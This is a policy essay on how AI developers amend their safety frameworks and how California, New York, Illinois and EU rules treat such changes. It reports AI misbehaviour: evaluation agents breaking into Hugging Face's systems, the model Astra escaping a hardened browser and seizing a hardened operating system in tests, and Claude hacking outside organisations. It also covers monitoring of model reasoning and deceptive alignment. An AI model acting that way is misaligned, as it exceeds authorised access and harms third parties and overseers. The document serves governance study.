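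Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, again with great uncertainty. METR gave little weight to informal polls in which employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. A company whose staff were 12 times as productive but whose models improved only twice as fast would illustrate the April footnote.

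METR considered it plausible that July's models had already crossed the threshold. (One unreleased model, which the review calls Model 2, finished training that month.) Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wrote as a reader of her colleagues' report, went a little further, saying that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have been crossed. Neither statement names a version of the policy, but METR was almost certainly applying the July wording. Version 3.4 was in force throughout the review, and METR's headline figure compares the present pace with one that Anthropic had actually achieved, a comparison that the July edit added.

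It is less clear that METR's central estimates meet that wording. If the old pace was 10 points a year, the new one is 20, and AI supplies 80% of the extra 10, then the pace without AI would be 12 (the second case in the table), and 20 is only about 1.7 times 12. But the estimates are imprecise, and at the upper end of METR's range the pace would be 30 points a year with AI and 14 without it, which is more than double. Under that wording, Anthropic can also count a doubling that it expects but has not yet observed, and METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress within a year. "Plausibly crossed" therefore seems a fair description, while "crossed" would be too strong.

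The multiple also depends on the baseline, and METR warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If Anthropic progressed faster during an earlier stretch of three model generations, the July wording requires a comparison with that stretch, which would make the multiple smaller. METR also noted that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate real progress.

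Outsiders can't resolve these doubts because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could say that this had happened and whether its findings depended on the missing parts. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports the reply of Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, who agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. This is a reasonable argument against publication, but it would be a poor reason to withhold the evidence from the governments that own a joint laboratory, since they could read it in confidence.

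### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic publicly filed the prospectus for its stock market listing on 26 October and amended it on 2 November, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*. Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that this amendment added text on AI safety. Anthropic amended the prospectus again on 10 November. In the November amendments, it first warned investors that it might imminently meet the threshold, then stated that it had done so, based on models it expected to have in the future.

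Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which reports the company's safety tests of that model, gives a different finding, but for that model alone. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) dates the model's release to 9 November, so the two findings appeared at most weeks apart. Both can be correct because the second way to meet the threshold depends on how fast the company's models are improving. Anthropic may count expected progress, so the company can meet the threshold before any model it has released would.

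The policy ties its duties to individual models. It requires an external review when a risk report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded is highly capable. If the company has met the threshold only because of models that do not exist yet, it could argue that no current model is highly capable and that the review can wait. Nothing indicates that Anthropic has made this argument, but the wording allows it. A joint laboratory could prevent it by stating which duties begin when the laboratory meets a threshold and which begin when a particular model does.

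The prospectus also gave outsiders information that the safety policy might not have given them so soon. Under the policy, Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis after it decides that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones. A company selling shares has a strong reason to disclose a serious risk, because it can face lawsuits if it hides one from investors. A joint laboratory would have no shareholders to warn, so its treaty would need to require management to tell the council about a determination within days, including one based on a forecast.

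On 30 November, Anthropic announced a 14-day waiting period and delayed a training run. Version 3.4 of its policy contains no fixed waiting period, and Anthropic appears not to have amended the policy afterwards. A safeguard that management adds outside the policy can be useful and can start quickly because it needs no vote, but management can also end it without one. Fourteen days would probably be enough time for a council to object to a training run, but not for its experts to examine the evidence thoroughly, since Anthropic gives external reviewers 30 days to comment on a risk report.

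### Correction or retreat

On a charitable reading, Anthropic was repairing a bad definition. Under the April wording, a laboratory would have counted as dramatically accelerating even if its progress had not sped up. The February wording had used a historical pace as its baseline, so the July edit partly restored the original idea. Anthropic also published both changes and explained the main one. Most importantly, it announced about four months later that it had met the narrower definition. It based this on expected models, whereas a company determined to avoid the threshold would probably have waited for finished ones.

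The less charitable reading starts from the timing. Anthropic narrowed the threshold in the month Model 2 finished training, on the day Kwa published his estimate. The people who proposed the edit had internal data that outsiders lacked, and they were postponing their own duties. In August, Mowshowitz predicted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that if a laboratory's model technically crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, the laboratory would change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He would prefer laboratories to honour a threshold even then. The July edit fits his prediction that a laboratory would change the threshold, if the April wording had already been met by then, though the November announcement shows that Anthropic did not go on ignoring the threshold.

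Whether the April wording was already met depends on the pace Anthropic expected without AI. In September, the company put its acceleration at 1.5 times the old rate or more, according to Mowshowitz's account of the system card for Claude Opus 5.5. Suppose the figure was also 1.5 in July, and the index was therefore rising by 15 points a year instead of 10. The April wording would then have been met only if the expected pace without AI had fallen to 7.5 points or less. If Anthropic's researchers believed in early July that it had fallen that far, the edit let the company avoid a determination it would otherwise have had to make. If they believed it was still around 10, the edit changed nothing at the time, and the charitable reading is much more likely.

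The evidence that would settle this, if it exists, is inside the company: internal estimates of the pace without AI from May to July, the date somebody first proposed the edit, and the papers sent to the board and the Trust before the vote. METR saw some of Anthropic's analyses of the speed-up and its forecasts for a future model, but much of that material is redacted. The November determination is weaker evidence than it looks because it shows only that Anthropic would accept the finding then, not why it changed the definition in July.

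The charitable reading seems more likely, mainly because the flaw in the April wording was real and the correction gained Anthropic so little time. But governments should not have to guess which reading is right. When the management of a joint laboratory wants to reword a threshold, it could apply the old and new wordings to its newest internal models, have the scientific committee check the work, and send both results to the council. If the results agree, the edit is probably the clarification that management says it is. If the old wording would require a safeguard now and the new one would not, management is asking the council to waive that safeguard, and the council can decide whether to do so before the new text takes effect.

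## How OpenAI and Google DeepMind revise their safety frameworks

OpenAI's chief executive can approve a change to the company's main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, and the board can reverse it afterwards. At Anthropic, the board has to approve such a change before it takes effect. OpenAI published the first version of its framework in December 2023 and a second in April 2025. In August 2026 it announced a rewrite, which it appears not to have published yet.

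### Who decides at OpenAI

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a committee of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and proposed changes to the framework, then makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course.

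The advisory group has little independence. Leadership appoints its members and chair for one-year terms and may decide without it, since the group cannot "filibuster". The critical review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* advises readers to assume that OpenAI will do whatever its leadership wants, and considers a successful objection from the advisory group, the committee or the board unlikely.

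The chief executive already made the final decision under the first framework, which OpenAI (2023) called a "living document", but that version described the earlier steps in more detail. A specialist Preparedness team, or any other team, could propose an amendment by submitting the new wording with a summary of the evidence for and against it. The advisory group assessed the proposal, and its chair forwarded it to leadership with a copy to the board. The 2025 text keeps the sequence of recommendation, decision and possible reversal. It no longer specifies who may propose a change, requires proposers to present the evidence against it, or promises to consult the board on appointments to the advisory group.

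Under the 2023 framework, the Preparedness team was also responsible for checking whether the thresholds still fitted the state of AI and for suggesting new ones. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded this team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains. An outdated threshold may stay in place if nobody at a laboratory is responsible for noticing it.

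OpenAI's arrangement has no waiting period, but otherwise resembles a non-objection procedure, in which a change takes effect unless enough members object by a deadline. If a joint laboratory copied OpenAI's arrangement, a director could loosen the policy and release a model before the council restored the old text, and the council could not undo the release.

### What changed in April 2025

OpenAI's 2025 framework sorts dangerous abilities into Tracked Categories, for which the company sets capability thresholds and prepares safeguards, and Research Categories, which it studies without setting thresholds.

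| Risk | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | Tracked |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Tracked |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked | Research |
| Persuasion | Tracked | Outside the framework |
| AI that improves AI | Tracked, as part of "model autonomy" | Tracked, as its own category |
| Autonomous replication | Tracked, as part of "model autonomy" | Research |
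| Hiding abilities during tests; undermining safeguards | No category of their own | Research |

OpenAI now tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI decided that persuasion did not meet these criteria and moved it to its rules on model behaviour and product use. It moved nuclear risks partly because nobody can study them fully without access to classified information.

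OpenAI also replaced four risk levels with two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and it needs safeguards before release. One that reaches Critical could create a new kind of threat and needs safeguards while OpenAI is still developing it.

OpenAI also changed how it judges safeguards. In 2023, it planned to repeat its dangerous-capability tests on the model with safeguards switched on, and to release the model only if it then scored "medium" or lower. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls this method deeply confused, because a safeguard that works against a plain question may fail against a jailbreak. OpenAI now calls the method flawed as well. Its advisory group instead assesses whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The paper objects that this phrase sets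 no required level of confidence and would fit any danger. As with Anthropic's move away from fixed tests, the new method is scientifically better but harder for outsiders to check.

Some of OpenAI's most important edits changed the threshold definitions, and its changelog does not list them individually. A model that enabled anyone at all to create a known biological or chemical threat counted as Critical in 2023 but only as High in 2025. The old High level also covered a model that enabled an expert to develop a new threat of any severity, whereas the new text covers expert help only if the threat is highly dangerous. Both edits loosen the framework. But OpenAI also began comparing a model's help with the tools available in 2021. This fixed baseline tightens the framework over time, because OpenAI can't judge a new model harmless merely because it offers no more help than last year's models.

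OpenAI made its Critical threshold for cyberattacks easier to reach. A model can reach it in two ways, one of which involves zero-day exploits, which are attacks on flaws that the software's makers do not know about. The 2023 wording required a model to find and exploit such flaws without human help "across all software projects", while the 2025 wording requires this only "in many hardened real-world critical systems".

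OpenAI made its Critical threshold for AI research harder to reach. One example in the 2023 text was a model that could find and confirm, on its own, a way to double compute efficiency. The 2025 text requires either a superhuman research agent or progress at five times the 2024 rate, sustained for several months. Anthropic's corresponding threshold requires only twice the rate of progress, although the two companies use different baselines.

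OpenAI weakened its testing commitments. It had promised to test models whenever their effective compute more than doubled, to have independent auditors check its evaluations, and to hold safety drills, with at least one a year recommended. The new framework requires tests before release and brings in outside evaluators if OpenAI decides that a release warrants it. The changelog mentions the change to the drills but not the other two changes. According to the critical review, OpenAI had ignored the audit commitment, so the new wording is "weaker but more honest". A joint laboratory's council would want to know about the missed audits before voting on whether to drop the commitment.

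### The rival-release clause

The 2025 framework also lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that a rival has developed or released a system with High or Critical capability in a Tracked Category without comparable safeguards. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's post announcing the new version, describes the trigger more narrowly, as a rival releasing a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

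OpenAI may then adjust the safeguards it requires in that capability area, but only if:

- it assesses that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the adjustment;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to validate this claim.

The clause is therefore narrower than a general permission to match competitors. If a rival releases a model that can help with cyberattacks, OpenAI cannot respond by relaxing its protections against biological weapons. OpenAI's safeguards must also stay stronger than the rival's, though the rival's may be weak. If OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 on an imaginary ten-point scale and the rival's rate 3, the third condition would allow OpenAI to drop to 4. Only the first condition could prevent this, and OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met.

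*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomes the clause, even though its author does not trust OpenAI to stay more protective than its rivals. A public claim that others can check is better than a silent reduction, and the clause might make it easier for the company to admit that its safeguards are inadequate. However, OpenAI has no deadline for acknowledging the adjustment, and no outsider has to agree that the conditions are met. Confirming what a rival has done may also be difficult, since OpenAI complains in *People must remain in control of the future* that it often does not know whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

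Competitors can also influence OpenAI's decisions without this clause. When the advisory group decides whether safeguards are sufficient for an ordinary release, it considers evidence including the "baseline risk from other deployments". The three conditions do not apply to that assessment. On a literal reading, the group could accept weaker safeguards because similar models are already available, and OpenAI would not have to announce any adjustment. Governments that negotiated strict conditions for a rival-release clause would need to apply them to these routine assessments too.

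Anthropic made some of its commitments depend on competitors in February 2026. OpenAI did not invoke its own clause about competitors in its August and September announcements about Astra, the first model it placed at the Critical level.

### Astra and the unwritten safeguards

When OpenAI revised the framework in 2025, it had not worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need. Instead, it wrote that for each Tracked Category it would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had no Critical models at the time and expected to update the framework before it had any.

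In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity. In July, agents running one of its cyber evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model responsible. According to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

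Astra, a different model, was not involved in the breach. OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security controls and began monitoring all agentic use of the model.

On 18 August, OpenAI announced a new framework, writing in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework because it needed a broader approach. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* describes this as a rewrite and dates most of the existing framework to 2023, although OpenAI had substantially reorganised it in 2025. The company also disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two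 weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold.

OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August. On 1 September, it designated Astra as Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026) and described the safeguards it considered sufficient for release. In expert-led tests, Astra had broken out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. On 3 September, OpenAI announced the release in its *Safety overview* (2026).

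The 2025 edit to the cyber threshold may have affected this outcome. OpenAI said Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems, which matches the new wording of the first route to the threshold. It did not claim that Astra could do so across all software, as the 2023 wording required. Astra might still have qualified through the second route, which covers planning and carrying out novel attacks, because OpenAI had not changed it.

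OpenAI isolated its training environments more strictly, limited access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities, and trained the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Automated monitors examined the model's reasoning and actions. If a monitor flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary during research, staff were expected to pause the work unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored activity.

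It is harder to judge whether OpenAI followed its instruction to halt. It delayed parts of Astra's development but continued work that met its new controls. It could argue that the instruction did not apply before 1 September, because until then it had only been unable to rule out the Critical level. It could also argue that the instruction stopped applying once it had specified suitable safeguards. Both arguments fit the framework's text, which does not specify what happens when a result is uncertain or require OpenAI to publish the new standard before resuming work. But OpenAI did not update the framework before reaching the Critical level, although it had expected to.

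If a policy sets a threshold without specifying safeguards, the laboratory must stop there until it decides what to do. That rule is stricter than most safeguards, but in practice it postpones the decision until a valuable model is on hold. The people who want to continue then write the standard that allows them to. Under the mechanical definition of loosening, adding the missing safeguards always loosens the policy, however good they are, because it replaces a halt with permission to proceed under conditions. A joint laboratory that reserves loosening for its council would therefore need a council vote to adopt its first set of Critical safeguards.

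OpenAI announced that its safeguards were sufficient 25 days after its first public warning. Twelve governments would struggle to examine such a proposal in that time, but they could start earlier. About seven months passed between OpenAI's first High model in cybersecurity and its first Critical one. A treaty could require management to submit safeguards for the Critical threshold within, say, four months of a model crossing the High one, and keep the halt in force until the council approves them.

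However, safeguards written early can't reflect what the laboratory learns later. OpenAI developed its tests of whether Astra would attack surrounding systems instead of solving its assigned task in direct response to the July breach, so a draft from the spring would probably have lacked them. The council could approve what the safeguards must achieve and leave the choice of tests to the scientific committee, so that management could add a new test without another vote.

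The problem extends beyond cybersecurity, since the published framework still contains the same instruction to halt for biological and chemical weapons and for AI self-improvement. Meanwhile, OpenAI has continued to change its practice. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and training frontier models without live internet access. Like Anthropic's 14-day waiting period, these measures are not part of the written policy.

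### A second framework with its own procedure

OpenAI has a second safety policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. This framework overlaps with the Preparedness Framework but has a different amendment procedure.

The Safety Advisory Group and executive leadership may propose updates to OpenAI's safety framework, as may several senior officers, including the heads of preparedness and safety systems, the chief information security officer and the general counsel. OpenAI's legal department runs the process and decides which updates are required. Management presents material updates "for oversight" to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, which is responsible for the company's compliance in the EU. OpenAI must publish a changelog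 explaining its reasons within 30 days of a material update. This deadline reflects the laws discussed in the next section.

A treaty should avoid two gaps in this procedure. It does not define "material", so the people making a change also judge whether the boards need to see it. It also does not specify who gives final approval, or whether the boards must see an update before it takes effect. The public may learn of a change up to a month late, whereas Anthropic must publish a new text by the day it takes effect.

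The two frameworks also cover different risks. The legal framework includes harmful manipulation as a category, although OpenAI had removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework a year earlier. The legal framework counts an incident as severe if it involves more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, a far lower bar than the Preparedness Framework's thousands of deaths or injuries. It repeats the Critical cyber threshold almost word for word but omits the instruction to halt development. OpenAI could apparently delete that instruction from the Preparedness Framework without triggering the 30-day changelog. As with Anthropic's Roadmap, how well a requirement is protected depends on which document contains it, so a joint laboratory would need one amendment rule for all its safety documents.

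### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025. The first version set thresholds, which the company calls Critical Capability Levels, for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. It described several grades of safeguards but did not firmly assign them to thresholds. In February 2025, Google DeepMind recommended a security level for each threshold and added an approach to deceptive alignment, the danger that a model deliberately undermines human control.

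In September 2025 Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its framework. Google DeepMind also extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. Most of these changes tighten the framework, but two well-informed laboratories still disagreed about whether manipulation belongs in a safety policy, and member governments could easily disagree about it too.

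In the February 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. This reservation is looser than OpenAI's clause because it doesn't require Google DeepMind to confirm what a rival has done or promise to remain more protective.

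That version also names internal councils that review the company's response when a model reaches an early-warning level. It does not appear to name anyone who must approve revisions to the framework, including changes to which models count as dangerous.

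## Laws and bills on changing a developer's safety framework

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all made rules about AI companies' safety policies, but none of them requires a company to get permission before it changes its policy. The three states require the company to publish a material change and explain it. Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice also promise to send each change to a regulator. (The state laws call the policy a "frontier AI framework", and the EU code calls it a "Safety and Security Framework".)

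| Instrument | Framework rules apply from | Changes covered | Whom the company must tell, and when | Reasons required | Who can refuse the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | "Material modification", undefined | The public, within 30 days | Yes | Nobody |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | The same | The public, within 30 days; possibly also a state office | Yes | Nobody |
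| Illinois' SB 315 | January 2028 | The same | The public, within 30 days; an auditor checks yearly | Yes | Nobody |
| EU Code of Practice | August 2025 | Any update | The EU's AI Office, within five business days | Yes | Nobody in advance, but the European Commission can act against a model later |

### California's 30-day rule

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) places its main duties on companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Each company must publish a framework, comply with it and review it at least once a year. If a company makes a "material modification" to its framework, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

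SB 53 does not define "material modification", as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out. The company therefore decides first whether its own change is material, and only the state's Attorney General can take it to court. Anthropic, for example, described version 2.1 of its policy as minor clarifying updates, although that version changed what the policy covered. A company that considered such a change minor under the law could publish the new text without justifying the change.

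The 30 days also begin after the change. A company could loosen its framework on 1 March, release a model under the new rules on 2 March and explain the change on 31 March. It must still publish a transparency report by the time it releases the model, summarizing its risk assessments and how it fulfilled the framework. A careful reader of that report might notice that the rules had changed, but the company doesn't have to point this out.

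The 30-day rule applies only to formal amendments. If a company switches to an easier test or interprets an ambiguous result in its own favor, outsiders may see only a line in the transparency report. The company sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any risk assessment for models it uses only internally, normally every three months.

SB 53 is stricter about exceptions, since a company that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. However, the company can avoid the penalty by amending the framework first, or by writing one vague enough to permit the exception. The maximum penalty for one violation is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that has to publish a framework.

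### New York's rule-makers and Illinois' auditors

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That version, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's rule on material modifications almost word for word. It raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations.

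New York also creates an office in its Department of Financial Services that may adopt whatever rules are needed to carry out the act, so it could probably define "material modification". The office may also require companies to send it their frameworks. California has no equivalent, so a court or the legislature would have to settle the term's meaning there. But the New York office cannot reject a new framework or restore an old one.

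Illinois followed with its own law on 6 July 2026, becoming the first state to require independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). One draft of California's SB 53 included yearly audits from 2030 (CalMatters, *SB 53*, 2025), but the enacted law omits them.

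Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the company chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, though the company may require it to read them on site without taking copies. Its report must cover whether the company has substantially complied, any material deviations and the reasons for them, and the company's internal controls. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, which also goes to the state agency and the Attorney General.

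Because compliance includes publishing and justifying material modifications, the auditor must decide which modifications were material. This closes part of the gap in California's law. But the auditor does not judge whether a change was wise. If a company halves its testing in March and follows the revised framework until December, the auditor can truthfully report that it complied.

A joint laboratory's council could use such an auditor to check how management applies the policy between votes. The member governments, as owners, could also read the full report, access that Illinois does not guarantee to its own officials.

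The laboratory might fall outside these state laws. New York and Illinois define the "person" who develops a model as an individual, a company or another nongovernmental organisation. All three states also require a framework only from developers with more than $500 million in revenue, which a laboratory funded by government contributions may not reach. The founding treaty might therefore have to include even the basic requirement to publish changes.

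### What the EU's AI Office receives

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their most capable general-purpose models. Systemic risks are those large enough to affect the whole EU market. Companies can show compliance by following the voluntary Code of Practice, but artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they may use other methods instead.

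The Code's first commitment, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, commits signatories to a "state-of-the-art" framework. The American laws contain no such standard. They require a company to describe how it approaches certain subjects, so a weak framework can satisfy them if the description is complete. A signatory that loosened its framework could break the Code even if it published and explained the change, because the new text might fall behind current best practice. But if all the leading companies dropped the same safeguard, best practice might no longer include it.

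The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires signatories to reassess their safety frameworks every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think a framework is no longer adequate, for example after a serious incident. Each update must include a changelog explaining what changed and why. Signatories must give the Commission's AI Office unredacted access to the updated framework within five business days of confirming it. Under the Code, the AI Act's confidentiality rules protect this information.

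The AI Office therefore learns more than the American public, and sooner. It also receives a report on a model's risks and safeguards before the model goes on the market, as the law firm BCLP explains in *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The European public may learn less, since signatories need only publish a summary of the framework, and only where this helps assess or reduce systemic risks.

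The AI Office cannot veto an update, so a company can adopt a weak framework without approval. However, the company may have to take models released under that framework off the European market. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to request information, demand access to a model or have it recalled, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It would have to show that the company had breached the AI Act, and an inadequate framework could serve as evidence.

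The procedure for updating the Code itself was less settled. When the Commission published the final text, the experts who had chaired the drafting of the safety chapter asked in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu that the Commission also present a mechanism for updating it.

### Who can change a number set in law

Companies write their own capability thresholds under all four instruments. The law sets separate thresholds for which companies and models the rules cover, and a company cannot change these by rewriting its policy. The American examples are the 10^26 operations, the $500 million in revenue, and the definition of a catastrophic risk, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

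State regulators can recommend changes to frontier AI laws but cannot make them. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers covered, but only the legislature can act on its advice. The department's review does not have to cover the definition of catastrophic risk. One earlier draft in the CalMatters record would have let the Attorney General update a definition directly, but legislators removed that power. Agencies in New York and Illinois can also only recommend changes to their states' laws.

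The EU has made its main number easier to change. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. As algorithms and hardware improve, the Commission can amend this threshold by delegated act, a procedure for changing non-essential parts of a law without passing a new one. It works as follows:

1. The Commission drafts the change and consults experts from each member state. Their advice does not bind it.
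2. The Commission adopts the change and notifies the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments.
3. Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three.
4. If neither objects, the new number takes effect. If either does, the old one stays. They cannot substitute a number of their own.

An objection in Parliament needs a majority of all its members, 361 out of 720, so an absent member in effect supports the Commission. In the Council it needs at least 20 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Either institution can also revoke the Commission's power.

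This is a non-objection procedure, and its voting rule matters as much as its deadline. In the invented laboratory with twelve governments, an amendment needed nine votes, so four governments could block it. If the laboratory copied the Council's proportion of governments and ignored population, a change would pass unless nine governments objected. A treaty could instead let any four governments stop a change by objecting. Four governments could still block a change, as under the approval rule, but a government that failed to reply would no longer count against it.

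The EU's timetable of three to six months would be too slow for much of what a laboratory does. Anthropic amended its policy five times in under five months in 2026, and OpenAI designed and approved its safeguards for Astra within weeks. The EU's timetable would be reasonable for a compute threshold that needs adjusting every year or two, but a broken test would have to be replaced sooner.

The Commission can also decide that a model below the threshold poses systemic risk, for instance after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, or that one above it does not. Parliament and the Council kept a veto over the threshold itself, but not over these decisions about individual models. This makes sense if the threshold is fairly simple and there are many models, but it leaves the Commission with much of the practical power to decide which models the rules cover.

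### Federal bills and two proposals for outside limits

Congress does not appear to have passed a federal law on safety frameworks by the end of November 2026, when the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were still proposing new rules. One proposed law is the Frontier Act. Anthropic also gave Congress its own draft bill, which leaked in the autumn. Zvi Mowshowitz calls the draft a variation on the Frontier Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. He doubts it would be better than no federal law, because it would override so much state law. Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate whose criticism Mowshowitz reproduces, objects that the draft would make it very hard for the federal government to block a company's systems.

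Federal law could weaken the duties states have recently created. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. Illinois will let companies follow a designated federal law instead of its own, but only if the federal law requires comparable independent audits.

On 30 November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed going beyond disclosure. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei wants companies to assess the risks before they train a new frontier model or begin using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release if they found the risk unacceptable. If a model was significantly more capable than earlier ones, companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help with research on its successors, compared with the 14 days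 Anthropic is trying itself.

Amodei also wants legislation to stop companies from training or deploying models that cross specified capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match. Mathur, describing this proposal, does not say who would revise the thresholds. If the numbers were in the statute, legislators would have to change them unless they delegated the task, as the EU has done with its compute threshold. The power to block a model could be useful even with outdated thresholds, provided that regulators could act on any unacceptable risk without waiting for a model to cross a threshold.

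OpenAI published its proposal a few hours later. As the Greek technology site Infocom reports, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, suggest limiting how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. The limits would be part of common safety standards and could change as people gained confidence in safety techniques and as human abilities developed. A company would have to show it had adequate safeguards each time a model was about to pass a limit.

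Under this plan, the limits are meant to rise as safety improves. Somebody has to decide when confidence in the safety techniques is high enough to raise a limit, and the people best placed to judge those techniques often work for the companies that want it raised. Altman and Brockman think society should decide how far AI surpasses human intelligence. They leave open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do, so the proposal does not settle who would change the limits. Infocom's report does not mention whether a limit would fall again after a serious accident.

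OpenAI would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Better models score lower, so a cap on ability would be a minimum perplexity. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore stay within the limit while its models became much more capable, so someone would need the authority to change the measure as well as the limit.

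### How well publicity works without approval

Disclosure takes little time or money, and it lets a company correct a bad threshold at once and defend the correction in public. Published texts also let outsiders find changes that a company's summary omits, such as the stricter forecast that Anthropic added to its research threshold in July 2026.

It is hard to tell what publicity has deterred, because companies rarely announce that they considered loosening a policy and decided against it, but one exchange gives some evidence. Calvin's complaints about Anthropic included the draft bill, a letter to Congress and changes to its safety policy. In the letter, the company had blamed "misconfiguration", not misaligned goals, for incidents in which Claude hacked outside organisations, a position it later walked back. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the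 letter and the draft bill better, but defended the policy changes as necessary for flexibility. Public criticism may have made Anthropic reconsider how it dealt with Congress, but the company did not restore its old policy.

The main policy change came less than two months after SB 53 took effect, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in version 3.0 of its safety framework. A duty to publish and justify changes could not have prevented this, because Anthropic was willing to defend the change openly.

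It is uncertain whether the duty applied. Calvin complains that Anthropic wrote a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" that "contains no binding provisions whatsoever on internal deployments". OpenAI also has a separate document for its legal obligations. If SB 53 covers only the compliance document, a company can rewrite its main safety policy without having to explain the change publicly. The law defines a framework as any documented procedures for managing catastrophic risks, which seems broad enough to cover both documents, but a company could dispute that.

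Publicity also has the least effect on companies that do not mind criticism. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar point in November when he argued that voluntary commitments were not enough because one careless company could endanger the public. He has an interest in rules that bind his competitors, but he also leads the company that has published the most versions of its safety policy.

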